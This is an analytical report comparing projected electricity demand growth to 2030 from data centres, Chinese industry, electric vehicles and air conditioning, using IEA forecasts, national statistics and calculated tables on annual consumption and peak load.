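China began a campaign against involution in 2025. Its main element is a guideline from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, to create a national market with the same rules in every region. In August 2025, the largest producers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar panels, discussed a $7 billion fund to buy and close a third of the country's capacity. The industry association started a platform for mergers in December, and the authorities announced plans to close polysilicon producers that don't meet new limits on energy use within a year. Polysilicon output fell in 2025 for the first time since 2013, and silicon wafer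 output fell for the first time since 2009.

How much plant closures reduce electricity demand depends on whether the plants were running, since idle plants use little power. At about 60 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a typical figure for modern plants, cutting polysilicon output by 100,000 tonnes would save 6 TWh a year. A cut of a million tonnes would save 60 TWh, only about 6% of the growth that the IEA expects from light industry. Lower polysilicon output would therefore not change the forecast much unless production also fell in other industries, such as batteries and cars.

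The IEA treats these cuts as short-term corrections and expects light industry to keep growing, though slightly more slowly than in 2023 and 2024. This is plausible because light industry includes many products besides solar panels and has grown through earlier slumps in individual branches. But the IEA does not estimate how much current production would disappear if companies stopped making goods they couldn't sell.

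Producer prices have since recovered. In October 2026 they were 5.7% higher than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *2026年10月份工业生产者出厂价格同比上涨5.7% 环比上涨0.7%* (2026). But this mostly reflects more expensive energy and raw materials, since mining prices rose by 27.9% while consumer goods prices fell by 0.1%. Manufacturers' input prices rose by 7.9%, faster than their selling prices. In *China's PPI continues monthly rise on higher energy prices* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua gave a similar explanation for the monthly increase, though it also reported that capacity adjustments had helped some industries.

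Other figures show that overcapacity persists:

- Industry used 73.1% of its production capacity in the third quarter of 2026, 1.5 percentage points less than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026). Car makers used only 66.2%.
- Stocks of finished goods were 11.6% higher at the end of September than a year earlier, while revenue for the first nine months rose by 6.6%, as the National Bureau of Statistics' *2026年1—9月份全国规模以上工业企业利润增长15.5%* (2026) shows. Profits fell by 22.8% in car making and 73.3% in steel, but doubled in electronics.

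Capacity use has risen from its low point in the solar panel and battery industries but is still falling in cars and steel, according to Caixin's *三季度工业产能利用率微升至73.1% 汽车制造业创10个季度以来最低* (2026). The sharpest correction may therefore be over in solar panels and batteries, the industries that the IEA discusses most, while car making could face a new one.

### Chinese industrial power use in 2026

Growth in China's industrial electricity demand had already slowed before the forecast period, from 6.0% in 2023 to 5.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025, according to the IEA. The IEA reported growth of only 2.4% in the first half of 2025, as US tariffs and a slower economy hurt factories.

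Growth has been slightly faster in 2026. The table uses January to October data from the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), and the increases are calculated from its totals and growth rates.

| Use in China | January–October 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity | 8,944 TWh | 3.7% | 319 TWh |
| Industry | 5,637 TWh | 4.1% | 222 TWh |
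| – of which high-tech and equipment manufacturing | 1,073 TWh | 8.5% | 84 TWh |
| Internet data services | 89 TWh | 40.8% | 26 TWh |

Industry added more than eight times as much electricity demand as internet data services. It accounted for about 70% of the total increase, far above the 44% that the IEA's five-year forecast implies, partly because mild weather reduced household use.

Chinese statistics define industry more broadly than the IEA does, presumably because they include power stations' own use of electricity. Under the Chinese definition, industry used almost as much electricity in ten months as it did in all of 2025 under the IEA's. Growth rates are therefore easier to compare than totals in terawatt-hours, and the 4.1% growth is slightly above the 3.8% a year needed to meet the forecast.

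However, most of the growth came early in the year. Industrial demand grew by about 4.6% between January and August (calculated), then by only 1.8% in September, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-9月全社会用电量同比增长3.9%* (2026), and 2.0% in October. The purchasing managers' index, a monthly factory survey in which a reading below 50 means contraction, was 49.4 in November, its second month below 50, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). China's domestic demand was weak, though exports kept growing strongly.

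The IEA (2026) forecast in July that China's total demand would grow by 5.5% in 2026, partly because of higher manufacturing activity. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, now expects only 4–4.5%, as Lin (2026) reported in *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉*. The council attributes the slower third quarter to a cool summer, typhoons, a high starting point in 2025 and weaker growth in energy-intensive industries. Weather explains much of the fall in household use but is a less convincing explanation for factories.

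The four traditional energy-intensive industries used 0.8% less electricity in the first nine months than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *财经聚焦丨从前三季度用电量看经济发展新动能* (2026). Use fell by 3% in steel and slightly in chemicals and non-ferrous metals, but rose by 1.1% in non-metallic minerals. This is a weak start given that the IEA forecasts 160 TWh of growth in heavy industry, much of it from chemicals. Electricity use in equipment manufacturing grew by 9.2% in the area served by State Grid, the country's largest grid company.

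By October, high-tech and equipment factories accounted for all the growth in manufacturing's electricity use. They used about 6.8 TWh more than a year earlier, while manufacturing as a whole used about 6.5 TWh more, calculated from the 1.5% growth Zhou (2026) reported in *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%*. Industry as a whole used about 11 TWh more, so mining and the supply of electricity, heat, gas and water accounted for more than 40% of its growth. Some of that growth may not count towards the IEA's forecast, which excludes the power sector's own use.

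If high-tech and equipment manufacturing kept growing by 8.5% a year, it would add about 600 TWh between 2025 and 2030, based on full-year use in 2025 estimated from ten months of data. The other 400 TWh of light industry's forecast growth would have to come from industries such as aluminium, textiles and food. The forecast therefore looks achievable, but it depends on a recovery in those industries.

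### How slowly would industry have to grow?

Electricity demand from Chinese industry would still grow by more than demand from the world's data centres even if its growth fell well short of expectations. The table shows how much Chinese industrial demand would rise from its 2025 level of 5,700 TWh at different growth rates, compared with growth of 460 TWh in data centres worldwide. All the increases are calculations.

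| Average growth in Chinese industrial demand | Increase 2025–2030 | Multiple of data-centre growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% a year, as in January–October 2026 | 1,270 TWh | 2.8 |
| 3.8% a year, as the forecast implies | 1,160 TWh | 2.5 |
| 3.0% a year, the low end of the IEA's range | 910 TWh | 2.0 |
| 1.9% a year, as in September–October 2026 | 560 TWh | 1.2 |
| 1.6% a year | 460 TWh | 1.0 |

Chinese industry would add less electricity demand than the world's data centres only if growth in its demand stayed below the weak autumn level for five years. That is unlikely without a long industrial slump, and industry in India and other countries would still add to the worldwide total.

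Data centres could also grow faster than the IEA expects. China's National Energy Administration forecasts that computing will use at least 100 TWh more each year and reach 800 TWh by 2030, as Wang (2026) reported in *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*. This is nearly three times the IEA's projection of 277 TWh for Chinese data centres. The Chinese figure probably covers more than data centres, because subtracting five years of growth at 100 TWh a year leaves about 300 TWh for 2025, while the IEA estimates that data centres used 117 TWh.

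Even if Chinese data centres grew from 117 to 800 TWh, data centres worldwide would add about 980 TWh, well below the minimum of 1,400 TWh for industry. Data centres could add more than industry if Chinese factories also stayed at their autumn growth rate, because Chinese, Indian and EU industry would then add only about 800 TWh together.

The data for 2026 so far fit the IEA's projection for China's data centres better than the Chinese agency's. Internet data services are on course to use about 31 TWh more than in 2025, and the IEA projects an average increase of 32 TWh a year.

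## Electric vehicles

In the IEA's forecast, transport adds at least 540 TWh of demand, compared with about 460 TWh for data centres. Transport makes up more than 10% of the growth, double its share in the previous five years (p. 16). Electric vehicles account for most of transport's increase, but the category also includes railways, and *Electricity 2026* gives no worldwide figure for vehicles alone.

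### Separating vehicles from rail

The IEA separates electric vehicles from rail for China, where vehicle charging accounts for 10% of the growth in national demand and rail raises transport's share to over 13%. By this report's calculation, Chinese rail therefore adds about 80 TWh. Subtracting this from the minimum of 540 TWh for transport worldwide leaves 460 TWh for electric vehicles, the same as for data centres. Rail growth in other countries would lower the electric vehicle figure further, but transport's share of global growth, given as "more than 10%", could be 11%, which would add 54 TWh.

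The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) allows a second estimate. The world's electric vehicles used around 250 TWh in 2025, about 1% of all electricity. By 2035 they would use over 1,500 TWh under current policies and 1,700 TWh under stated policies. The report shows electricity use in 2030 only in a chart without values, but it gives figures for the oil that the vehicles replace: 1.7 million barrels a day in 2025, around 5 million in 2030 and around 9 million in 2035 under current policies. Each million barrels a day replaced corresponds to 147 TWh of charging in 2025 and 167 TWh in 2035. At those ratios, electric vehicles would use 735–835 TWh in 2030, which is 485–585 TWh more than in 2025.

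The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2025* (2025) projected 780 TWh for 2030, near the middle of this range. These figures come from scenarios, so they may differ from the forecast in *Electricity 2026*, but an increase of about 500 TWh would fit both. Electric vehicles would then account for about 9% of world demand growth, slightly more than data centres at 8.5%.

### Growth in 2025

Electricity use by electric vehicles grew by 38% in 2025, from 180 TWh to 250 TWh, while use by data centres grew by 17%, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Both used 70 TWh more than in 2024, because data centres started from a level more than twice as high. Each increase was about 9% of the year's growth in world electricity demand.

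At 70 TWh a year each, data centres and electric vehicles would each add only 350 TWh over five years, too little to reach their 2030 figures. To reach them, data centres have to add an average of 92 TWh a year and electric vehicles about 100 TWh.

### From vehicles to terawatt-hours

Analysts calculate the electricity that vehicles use from the size of the fleet and how people drive:

electricity use = number of vehicles × distance per vehicle × electricity per kilometre ÷ charging efficiency

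Charging efficiency is the share of grid electricity that is stored in the battery. The rest turns into heat in the charger, cables and battery. The IEA counts these losses as part of vehicle demand but leaves out losses in the power grid. The formula gives annual electricity use, but the load on the grid also depends on when drivers charge.

As an example, take a million fully electric cars and assume that:

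- each covers 15,000 km a year
- each uses 0.18 kilowatt-hours per kilometre
- charging is 90% efficient.

A million electric cars, each driven 15,000 km a year and using 0.18 kWh per km, consume 2.7 TWh a year. With 10% of the electricity lost in charging, they draw 3 TWh from the grid. It would take about 153 million such cars to match the forecast growth in data centres' electricity use. That is nearly twice the number of electric vehicles on the world's roads today (just under 80 million, not counting two- and three-wheelers).

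The actual average is lower, at roughly 2 TWh per million vehicles, given that cars and vans accounted for around 65% of the 250 TWh in 2025. Many are plug-in hybrids, which burn petrol for part of their distance. The fleet is also very young, and a car sold in October counts fully in the year-end total even though it has been charging for only three months.

Heavy trucks use far more electricity than cars. Assuming the same charging losses, a truck that covers 90,000 km a year at 1.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre draws 120 megawatt-hours from the grid, as much as 40 of the cars in the example. China bought more than 200,000 electric heavy trucks in 2025, three times as many as the year before. On these assumptions, they use 24 TWh a year, as much as 8 million cars. Headlines about electric vehicles mostly report car sales, which don't include this growth.

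### China

Electric models, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than 45% of passenger vehicle sales in China in 2025, according to *Electricity 2026* (p. 23). The *Global EV Outlook 2026* puts them at nearly 55% of car sales. The second figure is probably more accurate, because the IEA published it in May, when it had data for the whole year.

China had ten times as many electric vehicles in 2025 as in 2020, but its transport sector used only 2.2 times as much electricity, presumably because railways used most of the sector's electricity in 2020. Transport accounted for around 6% of the growth in China's demand over those five years. The IEA expects the electric fleet to triple by 2030. Charging would add roughly 260 TWh and transport as a whole at least 340 TWh (both calculated from the IEA's shares), compared with 160 TWh for China's data centres.

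Electric vehicles used about 150 TWh in China in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity. The forecast increase of 260 TWh would multiply this by 2.7, slightly less than the growth of the fleet. But cars and vans use only about 45% of this electricity, because China also has many electric trucks, buses and two-wheelers. Tripling the electricity used by cars and vans would add about 135 TWh, about half of the forecast increase. The rest would have to come mainly from trucks and buses.

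Electricity use at public charging stations grew by nearly 50% in 2025 and has kept growing at that rate in 2026. Services that charge electric vehicles or swap their empty batteries for full ones used 16.4 TWh in July, 50.3% more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026). Internet data services used 9.9 TWh, up 40.1%. July electricity use therefore rose by 5.5 TWh for charging and swapping and by 2.8 TWh for data services (calculated).

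An increase of 5.5 TWh every month would come to 66 TWh a year, more than the average of 52 TWh that the forecast requires. But July may not be typical, and these statistics cover charging as a commercial service, so a driver who switches from a socket at home to a public station raises the figure without using more electricity.

### Sales in 2026

In May, the IEA forecast electric car sales of 23 million in 2026, up from about 21 million in 2025. Sales fell by 8% in the first quarter and rose by 4% in the second. In July, the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) still forecast sales growth of around 10% for the year.

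The forecast of 23 million sales for the year now looks too high. Sales from January to October came to 17.5 million, only 5% more than a year earlier, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence figures reported in 金融界's *10月全球新能源汽车销量209万辆重回增长，中国出口创单月纪录* (2026). Reaching 23 million would take about 2.75 million sales in each of the last two months, compared with 2.09 million in October. But a shortfall of a million cars lowers electricity use by only 2–3 TWh a year, so slow sales would have to last several years to change the electricity demand forecast much.

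The weakness is mostly in China. Electric car sales there fell by almost 20% in the first half of the year, according to Argus Media's *Energy crisis drives demand for EVs in 2Q* (2026), and were still 12% lower in October than a year earlier. The whole car market is shrinking, with retail sales of passenger vehicles down 27% in October, according to Youd's *China's PV retail sales plunge 27% in October* (2026). Electric models are still gaining share, and the IEA expects them to exceed 60% of sales in 2026.

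Chinese carmakers have responded by exporting more electric cars, with exports more than doubling in the first half of the year. Exported cars still add to world electricity demand, but only once people drive them. The IEA estimates that over a million exported cars were still unsold by the middle of the year.

The war in the Middle East has both helped and hurt electric car sales. Higher oil prices make petrol cars more expensive to run. At April's prices, a driver in the European Union saved 35% more on fuel by going electric than in 2025, according to the IEA. Between March and June, electric car sales roughly doubled from a year earlier in Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea and Vietnam. However, the loss of gas supplies has raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, which reduces the saving, and a weaker economy discourages people from buying any car. In the first half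 of 2026, sales of all cars fell by around 5%, while electric car sales fell by about 1%, so the shock seems to have helped electric cars overall.

The US federal government ended its tax credits for electric cars after September 2025 and stopped fining manufacturers that miss fuel-economy standards. Buyers rushed to use the credits before they ended, which distorts year-on-year comparisons. North American sales were 44% lower in September 2026 than a year earlier (Krivevski, *Global EV Sales Hit 2.15 Million in September 2026*, 2026), then 24% higher in October. Charles Lester, Benchmark's data manager, says the US market has settled at a low level without really recovering.

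The IEA has lowered its long-term projections for electric vehicles in the United States. Its 2025 study projected that they would use 2.2% of the country's electricity by 2030 under stated policies. The 2026 study projects 1.7% in 2035. The revision has little effect on the world total, because China and Europe account for around 85% of the growth to 2035 under current policies.

European policy, by contrast, has favoured electric cars. The European Union tightened its carbon dioxide standards for new cars in 2025, and electric car sales in Europe rose by more than 30% that year. In October 2026 they were 36% higher than a year earlier, helped by subsidies, fuel prices and a wider choice of models. The forecast is for transport to add more than 100 TWh to EU electricity demand by 2030, and current sales support this.

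### What would put vehicles below data centres?

Even if electric car sales stop growing, the number of cars on the road keeps rising, because few of them are old enough to scrap. The figures in the table are calculations of how much electricity electric vehicles would use at different rates of sales growth. They start from 80 million vehicles at the end of 2025 and annual sales of 21 million, and assume that nobody scraps a vehicle before 2031. Electricity use starts at 250 TWh and grows in line with the average number of vehicles on the road during the year.

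| Growth in sales per year | Vehicles at end of 2030 | Electricity use in 2030 | Increase from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 185 million | 630 TWh | 380 TWh |
| 5% | 202 million | 680 TWh | 430 TWh |
| 8% | 213 million | 710 TWh | 460 TWh |
| 10% | 221 million | 735 TWh | 485 TWh |

Electric vehicles would fall behind data centres as a source of electricity demand growth if vehicle sales grew by less than about 8% a year, and sales growth in 2026 has been closer to 5%. If data centres use roughly 1,000 TWh, as in the IEA's latest stated-policies scenario, electric vehicle sales would have to grow by about 12% a year to keep up.

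The table probably understates vehicle demand, because it assumes the same mix of vehicles and driving distances as in 2025. Electric truck sales more than doubled worldwide that year. At 5% growth in sales, an extra 250,000 heavy trucks would add 30 TWh and bring vehicles level with data centres again. The IEA also expects more sales in countries where people drive further.

China is the largest risk to the forecast for electric vehicles. Its fleet grew tenfold in five years, so tripling it by 2030 means adding 2.2 times as many vehicles as in the previous five years (calculated from these growth rates). Sales in 2025 were well above the average for that period, but they would have to rise further, and in 2026 they have fallen. A long slump in the Chinese car market would reduce electricity demand growth from vehicles far more than the end of US tax credits. If Chinese freight companies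 also stopped switching to electric trucks, vehicles would almost certainly add less to electricity demand than data centres.

Electric vehicles alone could add more or less electricity demand than data centres, but transport as a whole will probably add more because it includes rail. Even if electric vehicle sales did not grow, the 380 TWh from vehicles and 80 TWh from Chinese railways would together equal the 460 TWh from data centres.

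## Air conditioning

Air conditioning will probably add more electricity demand than data centres by 2030, but the evidence is indirect. The IEA gives no number for cooling alone, and its figures for buildings leave up to 860 TWh for cooling and heat pumps together (p. 16).

This limit puts cooling below industry, which adds at least 1,400 TWh. Whether cooling adds more than data centres or transport depends on how much heat pumps add. Cooling would add less than transport if heat pumps added more than about 320 TWh, and less than data centres if heat pumps added more than about 400 TWh.

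### Estimating the growth in cooling

The world uses around 2,900 TWh a year to cool buildings, according to the IEA's *Cooling a hotter world* (July 2026). This is 50% more than in 2015 and about six times as much as data centres use. The 2,900 TWh excludes the 80 TWh that data centres used in 2025 to cool their own equipment, so the two categories don't overlap.

In the Stated Policies Scenario, cooling adds 1,600 TWh to electricity demand by 2035. The table gives three calculated estimates of how much of that comes by 2030. Two spread the 1,600 TWh over ten years in different ways, and the third assumes that cooling keeps the 14% share of world demand growth it has had since 2015.

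| Assumption | Growth in cooling 2025–2030 | Share of world demand growth | Multiple of data-centre growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage growth every year to 2035 | 710 TWh | 13% | 1.5 |
| Same share of world growth as since 2015 | 755 TWh | 14% | 1.6 |
| Same increase in TWh every year to 2035 | 800 TWh | 15% | 1.7 |

All three estimates are below the limit of 860 TWh, but they may be too high to fit the forecast in *Electricity 2026*. In that forecast, China and India together add about 285 TWh of cooling demand (calculated from the IEA's shares). To match the estimates, the rest of the world would have to add 425–515 TWh, or 20–24% of all its demand growth. Cooling has accounted for 25% of demand growth in the Middle East and North Africa since 2015, but a similar share seems unlikely for a group that also includes Europe and North America.

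Cooling very likely adds more to electricity demand than data centres and probably more than transport, though the comparison with transport is much closer. Cooling would add no more than data centres only if it accounted for 8% or less of growth outside China and India. At 12%, it would match transport's minimum of 540 TWh.

Electricity demand for cooling grows by about 4.5% a year, compared with 14% for data centres. RenewEconomy (2025) ranked air conditioning second to data centres for energy use, but that can only be right for the rate of growth.

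The IEA has raised its projection for growth in cooling demand. Its 2024 *Outlook* projected that cooling would add over 1,200 TWh between 2023 and 2035 under stated policies, according to *World Energy Outlook 2024*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. That is about 100 TWh a year, compared with 160 TWh a year in the latest projection.

### Income, heat and efficiency

The electricity used for cooling depends on how many air conditioners people own, how long they run them and how efficient the machines are:

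electricity use = air conditioners × hours of use × heat removed per hour ÷ efficiency

An air conditioner's efficiency is the amount of heat it moves out of a room for each unit of electricity it uses. A machine with an efficiency of 3.5 that removes 3.5 kilowatt-hours of heat an hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity an hour, or 1.2 megawatt-hours a year if it runs for 1,200 hours. About 380 million such machines would use as much electricity as data centres are forecast to add to demand by 2030. Manufacturers shipped 200 million air conditioners in 2024, though many replaced old ones.

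Rising incomes mainly increase ownership of air conditioners. More than 80% of the world's people need cooling for at least part of the year, but only around 40% have air conditioning. Nearly 90% of households in Japan and the United States own an air conditioner, so most potential first-time buyers live in poorer, hot countries. The 2024 *Outlook* projects that cooling demand in advanced economies will rise by just over 10% by 2035, because ownership there is already close to its maximum.

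Air conditioners are also becoming cheaper. China makes around 170 million a year but has the capacity to make about 300 million, and suppliers around the world have large unsold stocks.

People run air conditioners for longer in hotter weather. Analysts measure the need for cooling in cooling degree days. For each day, they take the average outdoor temperature and subtract a base temperature, often 18°C, below which they assume nobody needs cooling. With that base, a day that averages 30°C counts as 12 degree days, and a day that averages 17°C counts as zero. They then add up the daily figures for the month or year. In China and Europe, the total was 25% higher in 2024 than in 2020, and in Japan and South Korea it was almost 50% higher.

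The standard measure doesn't account for humidity, which can make people turn on the air conditioning at temperatures they would otherwise tolerate. It also leaves out how many people have an air conditioner. Where ownership is rising, an equally severe heatwave adds more to electricity demand each year.

The average air conditioner sold in 2024 was around 20% more efficient than the average a decade earlier, so it used about 17% less electricity for the same cooling. This improvement was too small to offset the growth in ownership and use.

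### India

Only about one in five Indian households owns an air conditioner, according to the IEA's *India's electricity demand grows at night* (2026). Cooling already uses slightly more than 10% of the country's electricity, which works out to roughly 160 TWh a year.

*Electricity 2026* forecasts that cooling will account for over 20% of India's electricity demand growth between 2025 and 2030, up from 15% in the previous five years (p. 27). Cooling added about 65 TWh in the earlier period and would add at least 115 TWh in the later one (both calculated). India's cooling demand would therefore grow by about 70% in five years, compared with around 25% worldwide.

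Cool, wet weather can interrupt this growth. Indian electricity demand rose by 5.8% in the first four months of 2025. Then the monsoon arrived in May, about nine days earlier than the ten-year average, and brought heavy rain and lower temperatures. Demand grew by only 1.4% over the whole year, the lowest rate since at least 1972 apart from the pandemic year 2020.

Lower use of air conditioning explains only part of this slowdown. *Electricity 2026* puts India's cooling degree days in 2025 at more than 7% below the 2024 level, and the IEA's later annual review puts them around 10% below. If electricity use for cooling fell in proportion, India used 11–16 TWh less, or about 1% of its total demand. In June, when hot weather normally accounts for 15% of demand, degree days fell by 12%, which would have reduced demand by nearly 2%.

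India's electricity demand growth had been above 6% in each of the previous four years, so it fell by more than four percentage points. Air conditioning use may have fallen more than proportionally, since people who worry about their bills leave it off on milder days. Even so, much of the slowdown must have had other causes. Farmers pumped less water for irrigation because of the rain, and industrial activity was weaker.

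Peak electricity demand in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, has quickly become more sensitive to temperature. The IEA compared the state's highest load on each day in May and June with that day's average temperature. The extra peak load for each additional degree has risen fivefold since 2017, which the IEA attributes to the spread of air conditioners (p. 33). The state's peak stayed below 31.5 GW in 2025, but it could have passed 32.5 GW if temperatures had matched those of 2024.

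Rainfall of 24 mm a day now lowers the state's daily peak demand by close to 5.5 GW, compared with less than 1 GW in 2017, because farmers have switched to electric irrigation pumps. Hot days before the monsoon tend to be dry, so pumps may account for some of the fivefold increase that the IEA attributes to air conditioners.

India's nights are warming twice as fast as its days. On hot summer nights, air conditioners can use as much as a third of the country's electricity.

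### China and Southeast Asia

China adds more cooling demand than India, but cooling makes up a smaller share of its total demand growth. The IEA expects air conditioning to contribute roughly 15% of the growth in electricity demand from China's buildings to 2030 (p. 22), the same share as data centres. That is about 170 TWh (a calculation), or about 6% of the country's total growth.

The IEA describes air conditioning and data centres as an increasing share of electricity demand growth in buildings. Their combined share rises from about 24% to 30%, but air conditioning's share alone falls slightly from its 2021–2025 level of close to 17%. Air conditioner ownership in China has already risen by 50% over the past decade, which leaves fewer households to buy their first unit.

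Cooling affects the load much more in China's hottest weeks. In the southern province of Guangdong, each degree above 35°C adds 3–5 GW (p. 23), or about 2–3% of the province's 2025 peak of 164 GW. In Shenzhen, one of the province's largest cities, air conditioning accounts for over 40% of the summer peak.

An extra 4 GW of demand for 100 hours uses only 0.4 TWh. A few very hot afternoons can therefore strain the grid in Guangdong while adding almost nothing to China's annual consumption. A summer that is warmer throughout adds more to the annual total because people run their air conditioners for many more hours.

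Demand growth in Southeast Asia has varied even more than in China. Demand grew by 8.6% in 2024, a year of severe heatwaves, and by about 3% in 2025, when milder weather and slower economic growth reduced consumption (p. 143). The two-year average was 5.8%, close to the region's 6% average over the previous decade, so the slowdown was mostly short-term variation around a steady trend. The IEA forecasts average growth of 5.3% a year to 2030, slightly below that trend.

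### Normal weather and the El Niño of 2026

The IEA's forecast for India assumes normal weather (p. 135). This is reasonable over five years because monsoons can't be predicted that far ahead, but it makes the forecast unreliable for any single year. Rising air conditioner ownership and incomes add an average of 23 TWh a year to India's cooling demand, while mild weather in 2025 alone reduced it by 11–16 TWh.

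Because 2025 was mild in India, up to 16 TWh of the 115 TWh growth in cooling demand may be a return to normal weather. An unusually hot or cool 2030 would also change the growth figure.

During an El Niño, surface waters in the tropical Pacific become unusually warm, which changes the weather in many regions. The El Niño that the IEA warned about in July 2026 has become the strongest since records began in 1950, as Dixon reported in *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño* (2026), and November was the world's warmest on record.

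The *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, puts the probability that El Niño will last through January–March 2027 at nearly 100%. El Niño is close to its peak but will keep affecting temperatures after it weakens, according to the WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026).

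India's electricity demand has grown much faster than forecasters expected. In June, the rating agency Crisil forecast growth of up to 7% for the fiscal year from April 2026 to March 2027, according to Prokerala's *India's power demand seen growing up to 7 pc in FY27* (2026). The IEA forecast 7% for the calendar year. In late July, another rating agency, ICRA, forecast only around 5% for the fiscal year in its monthly update, *Electricity demand registers a healthy recovery* (2026), even though a late monsoon had prolonged the heat.

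India's electricity demand rose by 11.7% between April and October, according to Business Standard's *India's power demand growth to average 8.5% in FY27, says ICRA report* (2026). ICRA's new forecast of 8.5% for FY27 therefore implies growth of only about 4% from November to March (a calculation). Demand grew by 11% in November, according to Business Standard's *India's power consumption rises 11% to 136.54 billion units in November* (2026), so even the new forecast looks low. India would exceed the IEA's 7% growth forecast for 2026 even if demand didn't grow in January, February, March or December.

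Part of this surge is a recovery from the weak demand of 2025. In April and May, demand was 7.6% higher than a year earlier, but it had fallen by 1.2% in the same months of 2025. Over the two years, it grew by an average of about 3% a year.

Growth was faster later in the year, at roughly 14% between July and October (weighting each month equally). *Unusual peak* (Das, 2026) reports that demand in September came close to summer levels because of high humidity and a lack of rain. Dry weather also increases irrigation pumping, so air conditioners were probably not the only cause.

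The extra cooling demand from El Niño seems small compared with the total increase in India's electricity use. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *Energy systems around the world will feel the strain* (2026) estimated that El Niño could add up to 10 TWh of cooling demand in India between July 2026 and June 2027. India's electricity use rose by about 17 TWh in June alone, calculated from Deccan Chronicle's *India's Power Consumption Rises 11.62% to 166.46 Billion Units in June* (2026).

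The estimate could be too low, because CREA's central scenario assumed a weaker El Niño than the one that developed. But the estimate is similar in size to the effect of the mild weather in 2025. It is also consistent with experts' view that November's growth came from commercial and industrial demand during the festive season.

El Niño did not increase the need for cooling everywhere, as China's cool summer shows. The weather may therefore add much less to worldwide demand in 2026 than the Indian figures suggest.

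A very hot year can raise electricity demand long afterwards, because people who buy an air conditioner during a heatwave keep using it in milder years. When the IEA modelled a strong El Niño in 2026–27 followed by similar weather every three years, this added around 700 TWh to cooling demand by 2035, on top of the 1,600 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario. More than 60% of the addition came from faster purchases of air conditioners and the rest from heavier use of existing ones. If the current El Niño leads to many extra purchases, the February forecast for cooling could be too low even if the weather in 2030 is normal.

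### How much efficiency could save

The most efficient air conditioners on the market are more than twice as efficient as the average model sold. If all the estimated growth of 710–800 TWh came from new machines of average efficiency, buyers could cut it to under 400 TWh, less than the growth from data centres, by choosing the best models. Replacing old machines with the best models would save more electricity.

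Standards are unlikely to save that much by 2030. Air conditioners typically last ten years or more, so a standard that begins in 2028 would affect only the machines sold in the last three years of the forecast. Some of the growth also comes from people running their existing machines for more hours.

India has tightened its efficiency requirements for air conditioners every two to four years since 2009. This has helped make the average model sold there around 30% more efficient than the strictest standard of a decade ago. India's minimum requirements are still about half as demanding as Japan's. Matching Japan would halve the electricity used by the least efficient new models, but the average saving would be smaller because many buyers already choose more efficient ones.

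The IEA estimates that strict standards for air conditioners, together with building codes and changes in behaviour, could reduce the growth in India's peak demand by up to a quarter over the medium term. It doesn't give a separate figure for the standards. The saving in annual consumption could differ, since these measures have their largest effect on hot days.

The IEA's scenarios do not isolate the effect of standards either. IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025* summarises that year's Current Policies Scenario, in which governments don't tighten minimum standards and cooling adds almost 1,500 TWh of electricity demand by 2035. The newer projection under stated policies is higher, at 1,600 TWh, even though it should include stricter policies, so changes in the IEA's other assumptions must have added more demand than the standards save.

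Changing how people use air conditioners can reduce demand faster, because it also affects existing machines. A room cooled to 26°C with a fan running feels as comfortable as one cooled to 24°C without a fan, and cooling it uses around 25% less energy. The same saving across all of India's cooling would be about 40 TWh a year, a third of the forecast growth, though many households already use fans or higher settings.

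Six Asian countries, including Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, have set minimum temperatures of 24–26°C for air-conditioned offices since March 2026. They did so to save energy after the war in the Middle East disrupted fuel supplies. The rules don't apply to homes, where most first-time buyers will use their air conditioners.

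## Annual consumption, peak load and grid connections

The criticism that a ranking by terawatt-hours understates the burden data centres place on the grid is largely right about their location and the speed at which they add demand, but wrong about peak load. The criticism arises because grid operators have to deliver electricity at a particular place and moment, and two loads with the same annual consumption can need very different amounts of power.

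### The power needed for a terawatt-hour

The power that a load needs depends on how many hours it takes to use its electricity:

power (GW) = annual use (GWh) ÷ hours at full power

The table applies this to three loads that each use 1 TWh (1,000 GWh) a year. The hours are assumptions and the power figures are calculations.

| Load | Hours at full power | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre running almost constantly | 7,884 (90% of the year) | 0.13 GW |
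| Cars charging for eight hours every night | 2,920 | 0.34 GW |
| Air conditioners | 1,000 | 1.0 GW |

The air conditioners need about eight times as much power as the data centre, which spreads its consumption over nearly the whole year. A data centre's average load is typically 75–90% of its peak, according to the IEA's April 2026 study (p. 72).

Utilities size their grids for the highest combined load, so timing also matters. Suppose this peak comes at 7 pm on a hot day. The air conditioners then draw 1 GW and the data centre up to 0.13 GW, while cars that start charging at 11 pm draw nothing. If the cars all charged between 6 and 9 pm instead, they would add 0.91 GW to the peak.

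The next table gives estimates of the load each driver adds by 2030. Home air conditioning contributes around 600 GW to the world's peak loads today, according to the IEA. The estimate for air conditioning assumes that this contribution grows as fast as electricity use for cooling.

| Driver | Growth 2025–2030 | Extra load (calculated) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1,400–2,200 TWh | 160–250 GW | Constant use all year |
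| Electric vehicles | about 500 TWh | about 170 GW | Eight hours of charging every night |
| Home air conditioning | part of the 710–800 TWh for all cooling | 145–170 GW | Growth of 24–28% from 600 GW |
| Data centres | 460 TWh | 58–70 GW | Average load of 75–90% of peak |

Data centres add the least load, and they trail electric vehicles by much more in load than in annual consumption. The figure for vehicles is the least certain because it depends entirely on when people charge them. The figure for air conditioning excludes offices and shops. It is also far lower than the 1,000-hour example implies, because households don't all run their air conditioners at once and many run them for more than 1,000 hours.

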